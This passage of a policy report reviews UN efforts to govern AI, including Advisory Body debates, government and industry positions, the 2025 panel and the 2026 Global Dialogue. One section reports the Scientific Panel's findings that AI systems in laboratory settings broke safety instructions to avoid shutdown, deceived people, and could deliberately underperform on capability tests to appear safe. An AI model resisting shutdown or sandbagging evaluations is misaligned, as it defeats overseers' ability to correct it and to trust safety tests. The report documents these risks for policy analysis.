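Bryson had made a better argument against similar wording in the interim report, which described the science of AI as "at an early stage". She asked the members to delete it, arguing that governance depends on transparency about how companies create and test a product, and that sellers can be responsible for harm even if they cannot explain every output. This is a good reason not to let opacity excuse a company, but it does not show that the company can predict what its product will do.

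Assaad also questioned the value of having company staff on the Advisory Body, arguing that they should have brought a better understanding of the technology, and warned of a possible bias towards commercial interests. The article names Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies represented but not Google, where the co-chair James Manyika worked. The conflict of interest is real, but the article offers no evidence that company members were responsible for the disputed sentence. Researchers with no product to sell also describe advanced models as opaque.

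### Catastrophic risk in the Scientific Panel's report

The Scientific Panel, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025, was much more direct about extreme risks. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. In the summary of the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published on 1 July 2026, the members wrote that AI's capabilities were improving faster than methods for managing its risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Their examples included malicious use by people with little expertise, in fields such as biotechnology and cybersecurity. They also warned that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems were lacking.

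The panel treated deception as a behaviour researchers had already seen, and defined it as an AI system systematically misleading people or other agents about its knowledge, plans or capabilities. In laboratory settings, AI systems had violated their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Models may also recognise when someone is testing them. A model that can both deceive and recognise tests could deliberately perform badly on a test for dangerous capabilities, and its developers might then release it believing it was safe. The panel concluded that existing oversight could not adequately manage the risk of losing control of AI agents.

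The UN's Scientific Advisory Board took a similar view in a brief posted by United Nations University. The Board linked deception to loss of control and called for shared evaluation standards.

These findings weaken AlgorithmWatch's description of such risks as "future theoretical scenarios". They also make Bryson's comparison with pricing errors look inadequate, since a pricing algorithm does not try to mislead the people checking it. Deception in the laboratory is evidence that control can fail, but it does not show that extinction is likely, and the scale of any later failure can still only be forecast.

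Press coverage slightly blurred this distinction. Le Poidevin's Reuters report attributed to the panel a warning that there were no guarantees against catastrophic harm. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the fuller statement, which was Bengio's own comment in a press release. The summary makes a narrower claim, that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow their instructions.

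The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also covered present harms. It reported an estimate that people had turned images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South into sexualised deepfakes, and it discussed deaths linked to chatbots that reinforce users' existing beliefs. Among the promising responses, it listed human rights impact assessments, which Derechos Digitales had wanted from the Advisory Body.

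The panel recognised both sides of the earlier dispute over open models. With these models, countries can keep sensitive data at home and no foreign company can cut off their access, but the developer cannot monitor or stop misuse. The panel also found that companies largely designed the safety tests for their own systems, and that governments mostly saw the results developers chose to share. More than two years earlier, Apollo had asked the UN to help build independent testing.

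The panel described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before making important decisions about AI, but may get it too late to act. This is close to the Global Priorities Institute's case for precaution. However, the panel's mandate does not allow it to prescribe policy, so governments must decide which precautions are worth taking. According to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, the panel's next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

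## Governments and companies on the UN's role

The Scientific Panel needed the consent of governments, and in 2024 some of the most powerful governments did not want the panel. They disagreed about whether the UN, and especially the Secretary-General's staff in New York, should organise international cooperation on AI, though few disputed that countries should cooperate.

### The Biden administration's paper

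In spring 2024, US diplomats gave other governments a confidential paper about the Advisory Body's ideas. Lynch (2024) quoted from it in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, an article for Devex, a news site on international development. US officials wrote that any new "processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms" were premature until governments agreed on what existing UN agencies could not do. They accepted that the UN had a unique role in building consensus on AI, but did not accept that it should be at the centre of international work on AI.

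They were responding to a version of the proposals that came between the interim report and the leaked draft. On 25 March 2024, the Advisory Body had briefed member states on plans for a scientific panel that would report every six months, a high-level group that would meet once a year, a standards forum outside the UN, a capacity-building partnership with companies, and a small AI office. It also wanted a global fund starting at $10 billion. An early draft of the Global Digital Compact reduced that to $100 million, and the final report also suggested a much smaller sum.

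One American objection was that a UN policy forum might duplicate the work of the Internet Governance Forum and the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process that began in 2003. US officials preferred to give AI work to agencies with relevant expertise. For example, the Food and Agriculture Organization would handle food security, and the World Meteorological Organization would handle weather forecasting. This makes sense for particular uses of AI, but it leaves no agency responsible for assessing the technology as a whole.

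They also doubted that a scientific panel could reach consensus on technical questions. That was too pessimistic, since the Scientific Panel published its preliminary report less than five months after its members took office, although the report avoided policy recommendations.

### Competition inside the UN

Some of the resistance came from the UN's own agencies. Diplomats told Lynch about a "turf war" between Amandeep Singh Gill, the technology envoy, and agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which runs an annual AI summit, and UNESCO, which had written ethical guidelines for AI. The agencies argued that they already did what Gill was proposing. Because Gill's office housed the Advisory Body's secretariat, rivals could easily see the proposed AI office as an extension of his.

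The agencies could make their case directly to the Advisory Body. The UN Chief Executives Board (2024), which brings together the heads of UN organisations, contributed a joint paper on their existing AI work to the body's deliberations.

The rivalry among UN entities outlasted the Advisory Body. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the later negotiations, described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* how these entities competed for shrinking donor funds by fighting over mandates and lobbying governments to strengthen their own at the expense of others. According to Oweke, governments therefore refused to entrust the Scientific Panel's secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the successor to Gill's office, and preferred to draw on a working group of many agencies. Global Partners Digital had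 worried about the same kind of centralisation when it criticised the AI office proposed in the final report.

### Alexander's charge of a power grab

Fiona Alexander, a former technology policy official at the US Department of Commerce, called the leaked draft a "backroom UN power grab" in an article for CEPA. Alexander accused the Advisory Body of holding perfunctory consultations and ignoring most or all of the feedback, and said the draft's main proposals had "mysteriously appeared" in the Global Digital Compact while the members were still debating them. Alexander feared that authoritarian governments would use a larger UN role to control digital technology, and thought the UN's specialised agencies were more open than its headquarters.

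The dates support part of this. When the Advisory Body briefed governments on 25 March, its online form was open for six more days and most of the expert sessions had not taken place. Yet the list of institutions was already close to the final seven. The consultation could still change their size and frequency, but it was unlikely to change which ones the members proposed.

The final report gave the UN human rights office the roles that the interim report had left out, so the claim that the members ignored nearly all the feedback goes too far, at least for that report. The compact's early draft is dated 1 April, a week after the briefing, so its drafters could have taken the proposals from the briefing, which would explain the overlap.

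Alexander's account of the negotiations also weakens the idea of a power grab, because it shows that UN staff could promote a plan but not impose it. The compact was under a "silence procedure", in which a text goes through unless a government objects by a deadline. The United States, European countries, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan objected, partly because of the AI proposals.

### Kerry's case for smaller groups

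Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution criticised the same draft more calmly. He had liked the interim report's promise to build on existing initiatives, but thought the draft instead placed a UN "superstructure" on top of them. The draft called the need for global governance "irrefutable" without establishing why. Kerry agreed that AI required international cooperation, but argued that cooperation was already happening and did not have to become global governance.

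Kerry's main example was the Hiroshima Process, a G7 project on advanced AI. It combined Japan's work in the G7 with talks between the United States and the EU and voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from AI companies. This led to a code of conduct for developers, and by May 2024 a group of 53 countries supported the process. He thought 193 governments with very different interests could not have moved so quickly. A network of overlapping groups is also more robust, because work can continue in one forum when another is stuck.

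He doubted that the UN's climate panel was a good model for AI. Climate scientists can use a vast record of observations, whereas only a small group of experts has access to most of the data about AI. This limits what an AI panel can learn, but it is also a reason to have one, since the Advisory Body wanted the panel partly to reduce the imbalance in information between AI companies and everyone else.

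Kerry did see an important role for the UN in giving more countries access to AI and the skills to use it. He could accept an AI office that helped UN bodies work together, as long as it did not make policy. The office proposed in the final report comes close to this. His objection applies better to the report's standards exchange, which would still evaluate standards that other organisations had written.

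### The count behind the governance deficit

Kerry also challenged the Advisory Body's best-known evidence for a governance deficit. The UN AI Advisory Body had counted how many of the 193 UN member states had joined each of seven AI initiatives outside the UN:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019);
- the G20 AI principles (2019);
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024);
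- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022);
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023);
- the Bletchley Declaration from the UK's AI safety summit (2023);
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration from the following summit (2024).

Seven countries had joined all seven initiatives, 68 had joined between one and six, and 118 had joined none. The table shows where the 118 are.

| UN regional group | Member states | Joined none of the seven | Share |
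|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |

The count of seven countries that joined all seven initiatives means little, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement that only G7 members could join. Two more countries joined the remaining six, so without the G7 statement, nine countries would have joined every initiative. The count of 118 countries that joined none would not change, since every G7 member also joined the other six.

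Kerry replied that it made sense for the G7 countries to go first, since AI was most advanced there and they had the greatest need and means to act. This explains why the G7 started the process, but it does not show that other countries had a say in rules that might affect them.

Kerry also thought the count overlooked wider participation. He listed 19 countries from the Global South, including China, India and Brazil, that took part in at least one of several groups. He added that the G7 invited African Union leaders to its summits and that every UN member had taken part in adopting UNESCO's ethics recommendations. The Advisory Body had deliberately left out UN agreements, which made the exclusion look more complete than it was. But only three of Kerry's 19 countries are African, so his reply barely affects the most striking number in the table.

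The count also measures signatures on mostly voluntary documents. Ermert, in *UN enters the game as a global AI governance platform*, called these documents regulatory instruments, which overstates what the 118 countries had missed. The Advisory Body showed that most of the world was absent when the texts were written, but not that a UN forum would produce better rules, which Kerry disputed.

### What companies wanted

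The public record of companies' views is thin and consists mainly of trade associations' comments on the interim report. The company employees on the Advisory Body did not speak for their employers.

The associations generally wanted the UN to be a place for discussion. In a joint comment, WITSA (2024), an international federation of technology associations, and the US-based Consumer Technology Association wrote that regulating the development and deployment of AI was "well beyond the UN's international role". They opposed a new supervisory body and any requirement for developers to make their models public or disclose trade secrets. The App Association, which represents small software firms, said in its *AI Body Interim Report Feedback* (2024) that the UN "can and should" provide a forum for sharing best practices.

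Others were friendlier but equally cautious about rules. The US Council for International Business (USCIB) wanted assessments of AI's risks to focus on specific uses rather than the technology in the abstract. In comments it announced in March, the Computer & Communications Industry Association saw an opportunity to align governments and asked for flexible approaches that supported innovation (CCIA, 2024).

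Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies and civil society, thought the interim report was too general. *PAI's Response to the UN's Governing AI for Humanity Interim Report* (2024) welcomed the principles but said they urgently needed to be turned into practical guidance. Partnership on AI offered its own guidance for developers of large AI models, which covers disclosure of AI-generated media and documentation for businesses that build on the models.

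WITSA had feared a supervisory body and access requirements, but the final report contained neither. Microsoft's response was polite and noncommittal. In the post *Microsoft at the 79th session of United Nations General Assembly*, Sharrock supported a shared scientific understanding of AI's risks and benefits but called the report "just a stage in the journey" and did not endorse its seven recommendations.

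Industry's requests became more specific once governments began to design the new bodies. In February 2025, CCIA (2025) described the Advisory Body as a "useful blueprint" for the Scientific Panel. It wanted the panel to include company experts and summarise existing research, and it wanted the Global Dialogue to meet once a year without promoting particular regulations. Governments adopted much the same arrangement, and four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies. These similarities do not prove that lobbying worked, because many governments also wanted modest institutions.

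### What governments agreed to create

The Global Digital Compact had committed governments to only two of the seven recommended institutions, the panel and the dialogue, and left their terms for later. Spain and Costa Rica then led nearly a year of negotiations on the terms, which the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The panel would have 40 experts and publish an annual report. The Global Dialogue would meet once a year, not twice as the Advisory Body had recommended, and would not discuss military uses of AI.

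The most contentious question was the panel's independence from governments. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The richer countries largely got their way on this point. But the resolution left the panel's detailed working methods undecided because governments could not agree on them.

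The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports official statements from each side. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (G77), the main bloc of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but still needed robust capacity-building and full inclusion in AI governance. Denmark, speaking for the EU, welcomed the consensus as proof that the UN remained relevant, and stressed scientific independence and the participation of groups other than governments.

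This was a change from the summer of 2024, when European governments helped block the draft compact. They probably found it easier to agree to the more limited proposals.

China wanted a larger role for the UN from the beginning. In April 2024, a Chinese diplomat called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance and said member states should drive the process. At the UN in September 2025, China warned against AI governance becoming a game for a club of wealthy nations, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. This position appeals to the countries that the Advisory Body had counted as missing. It also explains Alexander's concern, since a process driven by member states gives governments more power than companies, researchers or civil society.

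### The vote on the panel and the US position in 2026

The United States let the August 2025 resolution pass without a vote, but on 12 February 2026 it demanded a vote on the 40 people Guterres had chosen for the panel. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 members did not vote.

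The US representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" important technologies. Newsday reported that the United States also would not give authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it objected to the "non-transparent way" Guterres had selected the panel's members.

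The first complaint does not match the powers of the panel, which summarises research and cannot regulate anything. The complaint about selection is more substantial, even though three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The General Assembly voted on a single list, so governments could not reject one person without opposing the whole list or abstaining. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian member, who it said had links to a state-owned bank.

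Speaking for the G77, Uruguay regretted that there had been a vote at all. China asked the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue". The United Kingdom voted in favour but told the members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements, which the August resolution had not set out.

A week after the vote, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI", as quoted in AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The Biden administration had also opposed new UN institutions but wanted existing UN agencies to do more on AI, whereas the Trump administration wants the UN to leave the subject largely alone.

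The United States has not ruled out all cooperation. In June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said officials were discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. They had not decided, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*.

### The first Global Dialogue

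The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United States took part at working level, with a White House adviser who emphasised adoption and economic growth. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) described the Dialogue as the first AI forum to bring together all 193 member states. But the co-chairs' summary lists delegations from only 163 countries, among more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

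Even the lower figure supports the Advisory Body's argument about representation. Only 75 countries had joined any of the seven initiatives the body sampled, so more than 80 of the 118 that had joined none must have sent delegations to Geneva.

Some of these governments had different priorities from the UN's critics and supporters. In the written consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Kerry had predicted in 2024 that many member states would care more about sharing AI's benefits than about the safety questions that dominate policy debates in richer countries.

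In its *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the European Union called for AI to benefit all countries but warned against a "race to the bottom" in which developers pursue advances at any cost. It also said that the political debate was moving faster than the evidence, and asked for the Scientific Panel to work without outside pressure.

Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) called the new bodies "mostly powerless" before either began work, but said they could set important agendas. It identified three obstacles: uncertain funding, rivalry between the United States and China, and the lack of any means of enforcement. It also warned that the secretariat might depend on donations from technology companies, which could threaten its independence.

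The first year broadly supports this judgement. In a private discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, some participants thought the panel's report had widened the UN's attention beyond capacity-building to include safety and security. Others found the Geneva meeting too abstract. The meeting's main product was a summary by the co-chairs, which does not oblige any government to act.

The rivalry has also produced alternatives to the UN. In June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Kerry preferred smaller groups like these, but they are less useful for cooperation between the two countries that lead AI development.

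The Global Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more meeting, in May 2027. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke expected governments to review the compact between October 2027 and August 2028. They could renew both bodies, start negotiations on a legally binding agreement, or end the UN's work in this area.
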